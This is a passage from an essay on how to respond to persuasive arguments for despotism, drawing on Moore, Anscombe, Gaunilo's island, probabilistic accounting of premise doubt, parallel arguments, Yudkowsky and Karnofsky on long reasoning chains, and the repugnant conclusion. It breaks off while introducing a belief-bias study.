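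Someone who argues for despotism usually agrees that murder and slavery are bad, and relies on moral premises too, for example that a government should keep its people alive. The critic therefore can't refute the argument just by citing an obvious moral truth, and has to compare one moral conviction with others.

McPherson doubts that the method works as well in ethics as it did for Moore. He thinks confidence alone is a poor guide, because wishful thinkers are confident too. He proposes five signs that good evidence supports a claim. The first two columns below give his assessment of two cases, and the third checks for the same signs in the claim that despotism is unjustified.

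| Sign | "I have hands", against the sceptic | "Torturing children for fun is wrong", against error theory | "Despotism is unjustified", against an argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident people are | Extremely | Very | Very in normal times, less in emergencies |
| Whether people without philosophical training take the other side | Hardly any do | Some do, and think it realistic | Many have, including willing subjects of despots |
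| How many beliefs would have to change | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Moral beliefs only | Some political beliefs |
| Whether the other side threatens trusted methods such as perception and science | Yes | No | No |
| Whether there is a credible explanation of the belief that would discredit it | No | Several | Several, such as upbringing in a free country |

By these tests, the claim about despotism has weaker support than the claim about torture, and much weaker support than the claim about hands. But McPherson's comparison also includes the premises, and those of an argument for despotism are often weak as well. They tend to include predictions about what millions of people will do if nobody restrains them, and few people should be 95 per cent sure of such a prediction.

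McPherson also gives a case where the method plainly fails. Physicists say that a brick is mostly empty space. Someone could reply that the brick is obviously solid, so the physicists must have made a mistake somewhere. This reply has the same form as Moore's, so the form alone cannot make Moore's reply good.

McPherson worries most about explanations that discredit a belief. Moral judgements vary with people's ways of life, disgust affects them, and powerful groups have an interest in shaping them. Sampson replies that evidence about errors in people's reasoning counts even more against the error theorists' own arguments. That may be true when the rival premises are abstract claims about the nature of moral facts, but it is less clear when they are ordinary claims about war and crime. This report later considers the evidence on how often revulsion misleads people.

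In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies raises a related objection to basing moral knowledge on intuition. Smithies imagines people whose intuitions are so deviant that teenagers torturing a cat seem to them to be doing their duty. If seeming obvious were enough to justify a belief, their belief would be justified, which Smithies finds hard to accept. The same objection applies in politics. A man who has revered his despot since childhood finds it obvious that nobody may limit the despot's power. He could use Moore's method to dismiss every argument for a constitution without finding a fault in any of them.

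Sampson answers that what counts is how much confidence a claim deserves, not how much somebody has in it. This is right, but it means the critic can't rely on the strength of the conviction alone, and needs some reason to think it is better founded than the loyal subject's. Opponents of despotism can point to what unchecked rulers have done to the people under them. The loyal subject has no comparable record to cite, or has only one written by the despot's own officials.

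A reader can know that the argument's conclusion is false without having a theory of politics. Smithies points out that a person who witnesses a murder can know that this killing is wrong and that some killings are permissible, even if they cannot state a principle that separates the two. Someone can likewise know that a particular regime is indefensible without being able to say what makes political power legitimate.

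### The charge of begging the question

A defender of the premise-finding rule said that a critic who starts from the wrongness of despotism assumes the point in dispute. Huemer thinks this complaint favours whichever argument was stated first. A nihilist's premises together imply that nothing is bad, and a realist's premise implies that something is, so if the realist had spoken first, the nihilist would count as begging the question. Since both arguments are valid, Huemer says the better one is the one with the more plausible premises. Sampson similarly describes a Moorean argument as an invitation to compare the two sets of premises.

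Many philosophers dislike this method. Scarfone, in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, collects their complaints, including Richard Joyce's remark that it is "an affront to the admirably anti-dogmatic tradition" of Western philosophy since Descartes. Scarfone's own objection draws an analogy with a court, which presumes that the accused is innocent. Once the prosecution has produced compelling evidence, the defence cannot simply repeat the presumption. Similarly, a moral claim may deserve belief until somebody argues against it, but then it needs support that stands up to the argument. Scarfone doubts that Mooreans have supplied such support.

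This objection is strong against a critic who only repeats that despotism is wrong, but Scarfone restricts it to counterarguments that attack the original support for that claim. An argument that people need security, and that only an unlimited ruler can provide it, doesn't attack anyone's grounds for condemning despotism. It raises other considerations, which the critic may still weigh against those grounds. If the proponent adds that people recoil from despotism only because their schools taught them to, the critic must answer that.

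Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish justifying a belief from persuading someone who doubts it. McPherson reports that the philosopher James Pryor thinks Moore's proof can help to justify belief in the external world, although it is useless against a sceptic. McBride (2017), in *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'*, discusses an explanation of this by the philosopher Martin Davies. Suppose a woman wants to settle whether there is an external world, and so starts by treating the question as open. While it is open, she can't count her experience of seeing hands as good evidence that she has hands, because that experience would be worthless as evidence if there were no external world. The proof therefore can't settle the question for her, even if someone who never doubted the external world is fully entitled to believe its premises.

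A critic with good grounds for condemning despotism may reasonably go on condemning it after hearing an argument for it that they cannot fault. But someone who seriously wonders whether despotism is justified needs to hear those grounds or be shown a false premise, not just be told that despotism is unjustified. A critic who offers only that denial can fairly be accused of begging the question when trying to persuade, but this does not show that the critic's belief is unreasonable.

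### Anscombe's refusal to argue

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took a more extreme position in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She was attacking theories on which any action might be right if its consequences were good enough. Her example was having a court execute a man whom the authorities know to be innocent. She wrote of someone who thinks in advance that this might be an option worth considering: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

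Moore compared his certainty about the pencil with his certainty about Russell's assumptions. Anscombe refuses to consider the premises, so she makes no such comparison. Her point is partly about character. A decent official who needs to calm a riot never considers hanging an innocent man, even as an option to reject because it would do too much harm. An official who regularly considers it will one day find a case where the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

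Moore's method lets people discover that they are more confident in the premises than in the falsity of the conclusion, which they can't discover if they refuse to listen to the argument. Refusal also suits only a few conclusions. Judicial murder is a definite act with a known victim, but "despotism" covers many arrangements, and reasonable people can be unsure whether, say, a general with emergency powers and no fixed date for giving them up is a despot. Calling a person corrupt for asking about the general would end a discussion that ought to happen.

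Anscombe did not strictly keep to her own refusal. When she read the paper aloud, her listeners proposed a case in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. In a footnote she answered that people who made such a demand could hardly be trusted to call off the war. She also objected that the case allows only compliance or open defiance, when the government might pretend to comply and arrange the man's escape. These are good objections to premises. She added that a person tempted in a real emergency is merely a normally tempted human being, not a corrupt one.

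### How much doubt the premises must carry

Critics who do compare can put numbers on the comparison, using the rule behind the earlier example with three premises. A person's doubt about a claim is 100 per cent minus their confidence in it. In a valid argument, doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. This rule, which del Rio (2021), in *Why undermining evolutionary debunkers is not enough*, takes from Ernest Adams and Howard Levine, is easy to prove. Whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. So the chance that the conclusion is false is no greater than the chance that at least one premise is, and that chance is no greater than the separate chances added together. In symbols, where U is doubt, C is the conclusion and P₁ to Pₙ are the premises:

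U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

If a valid argument has five premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the doubts of 5 per cent each add up to 25 per cent, so the conclusion must be at least 75 per cent likely. This minimum holds whether or not the premises are independent of one another. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent, and the conclusion must be at least that likely.

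If a critic gives the conclusion only a 10 per cent chance, the doubts about the five premises must add up to at least 0.9, so at least one premise has a doubt of 0.18 or more. The largest doubt can be as low as 0.18 only if all five are equal and no two premises can be false together. If the premises are instead independent and equally doubtful, the critic can be at most about 63 per cent sure of each.

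Critics of premises often treat a lack of evidence for a premise as showing that the conclusion is unjustified, and Del Rio uses the rule to show that this is a mistake. Suppose you win a game if a coin lands heads. Before the toss you don't know how it will land, so you cannot reasonably be sure that you will lose. In the same way, if a critic shows that nobody has given good evidence for a premise, that is a reason to be undecided about it but not to think it false. If the critic puts that premise at 50 per cent and is certain of the others, the conclusion is at least 50 per cent likely. The critic has refuted the argument, in the sense that it no longer establishes despotism, but cannot conclude that despotism is unjustified without evidence against a premise or against the conclusion. Del Rio leaves open that Moore's method might supply evidence against the conclusion, so even a critic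 who attacks premises may need it.

### Where the doubt falls

Rejecting an argument because its conclusion is false usually gives the critic some idea of where the error is. Suppose a valid argument has two independent premises, and a critic is 95 per cent sure of the first and 60 per cent sure of the second. The critic then learns that the conclusion is false, and nothing else. The premises cannot both be true, so the critic rules out that combination and scales up the probabilities of the other three until they add up to 100 per cent.

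| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 57% | 0% |
| Only the first is true | 38% | 88% |
| Only the second is true | 3% | 7% |
| Neither is true | 2% | 5% |

Confidence in the first premise falls from 95 to about 88 per cent, and confidence in the second falls from 60 to about 7 per cent. The critic can now tell that the second premise is probably the false one, without having found anything wrong with it.

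Scientists face the same problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from a theory together with assumptions about instruments and surroundings, so when it fails, scientists can conclude only that at least one of these is false. Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science, argued in 1979 that probability can explain why they blame one part rather than another. His example was a nineteenth-century discrepancy between the observed motion of the moon and calculations from Newton's theory. He supposed that an astronomer of the time gave the theory a probability of 0.9, and gave 0.6 to the assumption that friction from the tides was too small to matter. After accounting for the discrepancy, the astronomer would still give the theory almost 0.9, but would give the assumption only about 0.003.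 These results also depend on how likely the observation would have been if the theory or the assumption were false.

Michael Strevens published a general formula in 2001 for cases where the failed prediction shows only that the theory and the assumption are not both true. For independent claims A and B it comes to this:

new probability of A = old probability of A × (1 − probability of B) ÷ (1 − probability of both)

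With 0.95 for A and 0.6 for B, the result is 0.95 × 0.4 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.88, as in the table.

Blaming the less certain claim is sensible, but it can be a mistake, as two episodes from astronomy show. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers trusted Newton's theory and doubted that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them reasoned the same way and looked for another planet near the sun, but there was none. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced.

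The method also fails to locate the error if the critic started out equally sure of every premise, as did the critic at the end of the previous section, who had no more reason to doubt one line than another. If there are two independent premises, confidence in each falls from 95 per cent to about 49. If there are five, it falls only to about 78, so the critic can be sure that there is an error and still be reasonably confident of each premise.

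A worse problem arises when the critic's conviction already assumes that one of the premises is false. Suppose the first premise, at 95 per cent, is that one man may take unlimited power if an epidemic will otherwise kill everyone in the country. The second, at 60 per cent, is the factual claim that the epidemic will kill everyone unless he takes power. A critic who is sure that he may not take it would have to lower the second premise to 7 per cent. But moral feelings about dictators are not evidence about a disease. The critic's mistake is to treat the conviction as fixed. He condemned the seizure of power on the assumption that there was no such emergency, so he can't use the conviction as evidence that there is none. McBride quotes a principle of Davies's that covers this case: an argument gives no new support to its conclusion if the support for a premise depends on the conclusion already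 being reasonable to accept.

Before using an argument's false conclusion to reject one of its premises, critics should ask whether they would still reject the conclusion if they knew the factual premises were true. If they would, they should doubt the moral premises. If they are unsure, they were never as certain that the conclusion is false as the calculation assumed.

### How far the comparison with 1 = 0 goes

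The commenter who compared an argument for despotism with a proof that 1 = 0 was right about the logic, but the two cases differ in probability. It is certain that 1 is not 0, whereas a moral conclusion is at most very implausible, and the argument for it is some evidence in its favour. Suppose that a reader considers five premises separately, is 95 per cent sure of each, and separately believes that the conclusion is false. The reader then notices that these six opinions cannot all be right. If the opinions were independent until then, the same method of striking out the impossible case gives these results.

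| Confidence that the conclusion is false, before | The same, after | Confidence in each premise, after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 99% | 96% | 79% |
| 95% | 81% | 81% |
| 80% | 48% | 87% |

In the top row, the proof that 1 = 0, all the doubt goes to the premises. In the other rows the reader also becomes less sure that the conclusion is false. Moore claimed more than he needed when he said that he was surer of the pencil than of any single assumption. He only had to be surer of it than of all the assumptions being true together. In this example, a reader who starts about 82 per cent sure that despotism is unjustified, and 95 per cent sure of each premise, will still narrowly think it unjustified after the argument.

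A critic who keeps rejecting strong arguments for despotism without finding a fault in them should also become less certain that their conclusion is false. For the reader who began at 99 per cent, a second argument of the same strength, with five new premises, lowers confidence from 96 per cent to about 84, and a third lowers it to about 53, which is close to undecided. A mathematician, by contrast, would be just as certain that 1 does not equal 0 after any number of proofs that it does. If the arguments for despotism share premises, the second and third count for less.

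## Parallel arguments and distrust of long chains of reasoning

Gaunilo, an eleventh-century monk at Marmoutier in France, believed in God but thought a new proof of God's existence was bad. He could hardly reject the proof for its conclusion, since he agreed with it, so he showed that the same reasoning would prove something ridiculous. A critic of an argument for despotism can do the same, whether or not they are sure that despotism is wrong.

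### Gaunilo's island

The proof is by Anselm, who later became Archbishop of Canterbury. His *Proslogion* describes God as a being "than which nothing greater can be conceived", or the greatest conceivable being. The fool who denies God understands this description, so the being exists at least in his mind. But it is greater to exist in reality as well than in the mind alone. If the being existed only in the mind, the fool could conceive of something greater, so the being would not be the greatest conceivable one. It must therefore exist in reality.

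Gaunilo answers with the example of a lost island in the ocean that is richer and more excellent than any inhabited country (*In Behalf of the Fool*, by Gaunilo and Anselm).

| Step | Anselm on God | Gaunilo on the island |
|---|---|---|
| The hearer understands a description | "The greatest conceivable being" | "The island more excellent than all other lands" |
| So the thing exists at least in the mind | The being does | The island does |
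| Existing in reality too is better | It makes a being greater | It makes an island more excellent |
| Suppose it exists only in the mind | Then something greater is conceivable, a contradiction | Then any real land is more excellent, a contradiction |
| Conclusion | God exists | The island exists |

Gaunilo writes that if a man offered him this proof in earnest, he would not know which of them was the greater fool, himself for accepting it or the man for thinking he had proved anything. The University of Notre Dame's *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* sets out the objection in steps. If Anselm's proof is any good, an equally good one establishes that the island exists. No sound proof can establish that, so Anselm's proof is not sound. If the two proofs really are alike, this refutes Anselm's without identifying which line is wrong, and it leaves open whether God exists.

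Gaunilo did question a particular step in the proof. He refused to grant that the island surpasses real lands until someone showed that it exists, and he said the same about a being greater than all others. But a reader who isn't convinced by this objection still has to explain why the proof works for God and fails for the island.

Anselm accepted that burden. He promised that if anyone could adapt his reasoning to something else, he would find the lost island and hand it over, "not to be lost again." To distinguish his argument from Gaunilo's, he replied that Gaunilo's description of a being "greater than all other beings" needs a further premise that his own does not. He also argued that people can conceive of a thing not existing if it has parts, a beginning or an end, or if it exists in one place and not another. An island has parts and lies in one sea, so anyone can imagine the sea without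 it. According to Anselm, nobody can conceive of the greatest conceivable being not existing.

A difference between an argument and its parallel answers the parallel only if the original argument depends on that difference. Anselm's original proof used the claim that existing in reality is greater, and no claim about parts or beginnings. His reply looks more like a second proof, though he would have denied needing one. In *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974), the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga proposed a difference closer to the original proof. However many palm trees an island has, it could have more, so "the greatest conceivable island" may not describe anything possible. He thought that knowledge and power do have a maximum.

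### What makes two arguments parallel

Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, says that a critic using this method copies the core of an argument and varies the rest. One of her examples comes from Penelope Leach, a British writer on child care. Some people argued that group care must be acceptable for toddlers because toddlers adapt to it. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother dies will adapt too, but nobody concludes that this is good for her.

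The method also works on arguments meant only to make their conclusions likely. Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in many cases, since nearly all heroin addicts had begun with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger answered that nearly all had begun by drinking water. Govier thinks this reply casts doubt on the inference even if Podhoretz meant it only as a likely one. The reply also helps a reader find the mistake, which is to confuse the proportion of addicts who once smoked marijuana with the proportion of marijuana smokers who become addicts.

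Two arguments can look alike without being parallel. "Joe is famous; anyone who is famous is rich; therefore Joe is rich" has the same grammar as "Sherlock Holmes is fictional; anyone who is fictional is real; therefore Sherlock Holmes is real." Govier denies that they are parallel, because "fictional" and "real" do not work like ordinary descriptions. So a critic has to judge which features of the original argument matter before constructing a parallel, and the proponent may dispute that judgement.

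For this reason, Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, regards a parallel argument as a less direct proof of invalidity than a possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. He gives this example: if it doesn't rain, my parents are coming; it doesn't rain; therefore my father is coming. A critic could replace "my father" with "the plumber" and get an obviously bad argument, but the original is valid because my parents can't both come without my father. An arguer can also answer the charge of invalidity by adding an unstated premise, but she must then defend it. Krabbe concludes that critics can pin an opponent down to a formal fallacy, but "only if she lets us."

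In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie used a parallel against an argument that looks valid. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick had stated the argument without endorsing it. Its premises are that I always have most reason to do what is best for my own happiness, that I also always have most reason to do what morality requires, and that the two always coincide only if something like a god governs the universe. Its conclusion is that something like a god does govern the universe. Mackie compared this to a commander who reasons that his army will be wiped out if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength and he does not withdraw. The commander must not let his army be wiped out, and he must not let down his allies by withdrawing, so he concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. But he cannot learn what the enemy is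 doing by deciding what he himself ought to do. A proponent of despotism makes the same mistake by arguing that the country must have peace, that only a kind ruler can bring it, and that the ruler will therefore be kind.

### The general and the admiral

The arguments for despotism that are hardest to refute are valid and state all their premises. A parallel argument cannot show that a valid form is invalid, so the critic has to reuse one of the argument's own premises and derive something false from it.

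Suppose the staff of the general from the earlier examples argue as follows:

1. Any group that has thought carefully, and is convinced that only its own unlimited rule can prevent civil war, ought to have unlimited power.
2. We have thought carefully and are convinced of this about ourselves.
3. So we ought to have unlimited power.

The admiral's staff have thought just as carefully and are convinced that only the admiral can prevent the war. Line 1 implies that they ought to have unlimited power too. But two groups cannot both hold unlimited power over the same country, because each would have to be free of any check by the other. If both staffs meet the condition in line 1, then line 1 is false. The critic has not assumed that despotism is wrong, so an admirer of despots should find the objection just as strong.

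The general's staff could say that each group ought only to *try* to take power, as two chess players both try to win. This removes the contradiction, but line 1 then implies that the army and the navy ought to fight for control of the country, which is the civil war it was supposed to prevent.

Their better reply is to change line 1 so that power belongs to the group that can prevent the war, whatever anyone is convinced of. If that group is the general's, the admiral's argument has a false premise and the parallel fails. But the general's staff must now show that it is, and they cannot cite their own conviction, because the admiral's staff are equally convinced. They need evidence that people outside both staffs can check. The parallel does not refute the revised argument, but it makes the general's staff state a factual claim that they had previously supported only with their own confidence.

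Proponents can also use parallels. In an example from *Arguments from parallel reasoning* (van Laar, 2014), a woman accepts that police drones with cameras are cost-effective but objects that they invade privacy. The proponent replies that she would accept cameras on satellites for the same reason, despite the same worry. The general's staff might likewise remind citizens that they let him rule by decree during a flood. The citizens would then have to find a relevant difference, for instance that the flood powers expired after a month and parliament could have ended them sooner.

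### Ten steps at 90 per cent

A listener who has no parallel to offer may still doubt an argument because it is long. Shigalyov wanted ten evenings to present his ten chapters. If each chapter adds one independent step, and a listener is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

| Confidence in each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
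|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

So a listener can find every chapter convincing and still reasonably decline to accept the whole argument. Length matters much less when each step is nearly certain. If each of a thousand steps is 99.999 per cent certain, the conclusion is still about 99 per cent certain, which is why the long chain of proofs behind Pythagoras' theorem could rightly convince Hobbes.

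The 35 per cent is the chance that the argument is sound, but its conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. If the listener gives the conclusion a 20 per cent chance in that case, its total probability is about 48 per cent. Several arguments also support a conclusion better than one. If three independent arguments each have a 35 per cent chance of being sound, there is about a 72 per cent chance that at least one is.

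The steps may not be independent either. If people never keep agreements without force, an unenforced treaty between warring towns will almost certainly collapse, so a listener who accepts the first claim should have little doubt about the second. With ten steps at 90 per cent each, the chance that all are true can be as high as 90 per cent, if the steps are either all true or all false. It can also be as low as zero, because the ten doubts add up to 100 per cent and the rule about adding doubts then guarantees no minimum above zero.

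The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against carelessly multiplying the probabilities of successive stages in *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* (2016). In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thought that people who calculate this way fail to imagine how much they would change their minds after seeing the early stages succeed. If Trump's chance had been 50 per cent at the first stage and, once he had passed it, 80 per cent at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been about 16 per cent.

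Yudkowsky added that people overlook alternative routes to an outcome and tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about. A critic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Suppose a critic is 90 per cent sure that the general keeps order, then splits that claim into ten about his health, his officers, their pay and so on. If the critic treats the ten as independent, they must average about 99 per cent each to preserve the original 90. Giving each one 90 per cent out of habit lowers the total to 35 per cent without any new evidence.

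The general's staff could use a parallel argument against the constitution. They could list ten things that must go right for it to survive the crisis, give each a 90 per cent chance, and conclude that freedom has only a 35 per cent chance. Anyone who rejects this calculation needs a better reason than the number of steps to distrust the argument for despotism.

### Weighing several lines of thought

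*Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasts two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the problem, makes a best guess about each part, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person considers the problem from several perspectives, notes which decision each one supports, and weighs them against each other. A perspective that rests on very uncertain claims gets limited weight, however extreme its conclusion.

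The limit matters when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a long argument implies a 1 per cent chance that only the general's unlimited rule can prevent a war that would kill a million people. A sequence thinker multiplies the two figures and counts 10,000 lives in favour of his rule. If the staff now say the war would kill a hundred million, the figure rises to a million lives, even though nobody has produced better evidence. A cluster thinker would give the argument about as much weight as before, and would also consider how earlier rulers with unlimited power behaved and whether people outside the staff agree.

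Karnofsky favoured cluster thinking for final decisions, but thought sequence thinking was better for finding new ideas and for letting others see exactly where they disagree. A critic can therefore work through an argument for despotism line by line to learn from it, and still refuse to act on its conclusion. But cluster thinking gives no reason to call any line false, and others can't easily inspect the weight given to each perspective. It also works badly when the perspectives share a source. If a despot controls the newspapers and schools, for example, both may favour him, and so may the memories they shaped in his subjects.

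### When being convinced is weak evidence

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of ancient history. Velikovsky's book convinced Alexander, then a rebuttal convinced him just as much, and then so did the replies to the rebuttal. He concluded that in this field, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. In psychology, "learned helplessness" describes animals that stop trying to escape shocks after finding that nothing they do makes a difference.

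His reasoning has a basis in probability. An argument that sounds good is evidence for its conclusion only if good-sounding arguments turn up more often for true conclusions than for false ones. Suppose a theorist could produce a persuasive case for despotism 90 per cent of the time if despotism were justified, and also 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing such a case should not make anyone more confident that despotism is justified. If the second figure were 30 per cent, the case would triple the odds that despotism is justified, and a listener who began at 1 per cent should move to about 3 per cent.

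Alexander limits this attitude to notoriously deceptive arguments in subjects he knows little about, and says he mostly trusts his own reason elsewhere. This limit explains why Hobbes was right to let Euclid convince him. It is harder to write a false geometric proof that survives careful checking than a plausible false history. Political theory is closer to history, though a reader who knows the subject well is better at telling bad arguments from good ones.

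### People who conclude that they should rule

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people should also distrust their own reasoning when they conclude that they should seize power for everyone's good. He suggested that our ancestors who took power gained status and left more descendants, and that sincerely believing in their own good intentions helped them take it. Human brains may therefore produce that belief whether or not it is true, so the fact that seizing power seems right to the person who would hold it is poor evidence that it is right. Yudkowsky recommended a rule against seizing power for the good of the group, even when doing so appears to benefit the group. He allowed that a mind that power could not corrupt might not need this rule.

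The evolutionary story is speculative, but the suspicion doesn't depend on it. The general's staff and the admiral's staff cannot both be right, so careful people in their position sometimes reach this conclusion wrongly. If the general knows this and has no independent evidence that he is the exception, he should be less confident than his reasoning makes him feel.

Suspicion of this kind counts against judgements that only the general can make, such as his estimate of how well he would rule, but much less against evidence that others can check. If he produces a captured invasion plan, his ambition is a reason to have somebody else examine it, but does not show that it is forged. People who would lose power under a reform have a similar motive to find fault with it, so a senator who opposes the general should also ask how much he is protecting his own seat rather than the constitution.

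### When distrust becomes an excuse

Someone who distrusts an argument because of its length or its author may say they are unconvinced, but not that the conclusion is false, because their distrust is not evidence against it. Such distrust returns people to whatever they believed before, so it protects the institutions they already live under, whether those are free or despotic.

Discounting an argument for its length is fair only if a person would apply the same discount to a conclusion they liked. The case for a free press also has many steps: officials hide their failures, reporters will find them out, and voters will read the reports and act on them. A critic who accepts that case after one reading but dismisses an equally long case for censorship because long arguments are unreliable is using length as a pretext.

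Distrust is also a poor excuse for not checking an argument when checking is easy. A reader can examine the six-line argument from freedom to despotism in a few minutes and find the phrase whose meaning changes. The guests at the name-day party had a better excuse, because hearing Shigalyov out would have taken ten evenings. But a minister who must decide by tomorrow whether to grant emergency powers to the general is making a decision even if she refuses. If she refuses only because his case is long, she has ignored what will happen if he is right.

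## The case for accepting the conclusion, and how often revulsion misleads

Critics who weigh a moral conviction against the premises of an argument sometimes find more reason to accept the premises than to keep the conviction. In the earlier example with five premises, a reader who began 80 per cent sure that despotism is unjustified ended at 48 per cent, and so should lean slightly towards thinking it justified. Philosophers usually call accepting such a conclusion biting the bullet.

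The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart was famous for accepting conclusions that others found repugnant. He was a utilitarian, which means he thought the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. His critic H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man, a case much like Anscombe's judicial execution. Smart disliked the result but conceded that a utilitarian would have to approve if the sheriff really had no better option. He had written in 1956 that common moral opinion contains a good deal of superstition and confusion, and so is a poor test of a theory. Daniel Dennett's *Philosophical Lexicon*, a joke dictionary that turns philosophers' names into ordinary words, defines the verb "to outsmart" as embracing the absurd conclusion an opponent has drawn from one's views. In its sample sentence, a philosopher boasts of having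 outsmarted his critics by agreeing that it is sometimes just to hang an innocent man.

The serious case for accepting a conclusion that seems absurd rests on consistency. Suppose a slaveholder in 1780 agrees that nobody may own a person who has done no wrong, and that the people he owns have done no wrong. It follows that he may not own them. Freeing them would ruin him, and the conclusion strikes him and all his neighbours as absurd. If he may reject any argument whose conclusion strikes him as absurd, no argument can oblige him to free them.

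Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote an essay around 1785 arguing that sex between men harmed nobody and that the state should not punish it. English law at the time made it a hanging offence. Bentham thought the law rested mainly on disgust, which he did not count as a reason to punish anyone. He never published the essay, which first appeared in print in 1978, after England had repealed the law.

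### Rights for brutes

Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in January 1792. Later that year Thomas Taylor, an English translator of Plato, anonymously published a parody, *Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. In the preface he pretends to hope that "this amazing rage for liberty" will grow until people abolish all government and demand rights for animals too. Like Gaunilo, he used a parallel argument. If Wollstonecraft's reasoning proved that women have equal rights, he implied, it would prove the same of dogs and horses, which is ridiculous, so her reasoning must be bad.

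Wollstonecraft had already replied in her first chapter, where she wrote that human beings stand above animals because of their reason. Taylor therefore argued that animals reason too. According to the Philaletheians, who publish his text online, he infers that people should not eat animals, recommends learning their language, and ends by describing magpies as natural musicians, oxen as arithmeticians and dogs as actors.

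A reader who wants to defend Wollstonecraft can insist that humans and animals differ in their ability to reason, or can accept that animals have rights. Bentham had given grounds for the second answer in 1789, when he wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. A century after Taylor, the English campaigner Henry Salt, in a passage reprinted in the *Victorian Anthology*, called Taylor's book an example of how "the mockery of one generation may become the reality of the next."

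Salt was partly right. Many people now believe that animals have some rights, but hardly anyone believes in the equality with humans that Taylor pretended to defend, and nobody has found an ox that can do arithmetic. Taylor's stated conclusion is still false, but a weaker one close to it turned out to be reasonable. A reader who dismissed the whole argument as absurd would have missed that weaker conclusion.

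Edmund Burke had set a similar trap in *A Vindication of Natural Society* (1756). He imitated Lord Bolingbroke, who had attacked revealed religion, and turned the same kind of reasoning against every form of government. He expected readers to recoil from the conclusion and then distrust Bolingbroke. Some missed the irony, so he explained it in the preface to the second edition. William Godwin recognized the irony but thought the evils of government that Burke described were real, and he went on to defend a form of anarchism. Most people, unlike Godwin, still find the *Vindication*'s conclusion absurd.

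Lists of absurd conclusions that came true show that revulsion can be wrong. They are little help in estimating how often it is wrong, because people forget the far larger number of despised arguments that everybody rightly ignored. Burke's parody, for example, rarely appears on such lists because its conclusion did not come true.

### The repugnant conclusion

The longest-running philosophical debate about accepting an unwelcome conclusion is in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named its central example the repugnant conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) present it in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, the conclusion says, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal,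 even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

This result follows from simply adding up well-being, but it also follows from premises that do not explicitly involve addition. In the table below, 100 is an excellent life and 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| World | Who lives there | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people | 100 | 1,000 billion |
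| B | The same 10 billion, plus 9,990 billion others | 101 for the 10 billion, 1 for the others | 11,000 billion |
| C | Everybody who lives in B | 2 | 20,000 billion |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people have almost twice as much total well-being and share it equally. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. But everyone in C has a life barely worth living.

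Parfit spent many years looking for a theory that would avoid this. Each way of blocking the argument has implications that are hard to accept. Someone who compares worlds by average well-being, for example, can deny that B is better than A. But suppose everyone alive is in agony at −100. Adding people who suffer at −90 raises the average, so on this view it improves the world.

Zuber and his 28 co-authors agreed that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to make a theory of population ethics inadequate. Some of them think the conclusion is true, others are unsure, and others think it makes no sense. Their agreement isn't proof of anything, and many philosophers still consider the conclusion a serious objection to any theory that implies it. But it is a clear example of specialists deciding that revulsion should be one consideration among several and should not be enough on its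 own to reject a theory.

One reason to give this particular revulsion less weight is that nobody can picture ten trillion people. We imagine a crowd, find its life dreary, and hardly register whether it contains ten billion people or a thousand times as many. Opponents of despotism do not have this problem, because despots have ruled countries of ordinary size and some of their subjects wrote about what it was like.

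### What disbelief does to logic

Psychologists have measured how much an argument's conclusion affects people's judgement of its logic. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students at Plymouth Polytechnic to assume that a set of statements was true and judge whether a conclusion followed. One set consisted of the statements that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe, but it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, even though this is obviously true.

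The table gives the percentage of answers in which students said that the conclusion followed.

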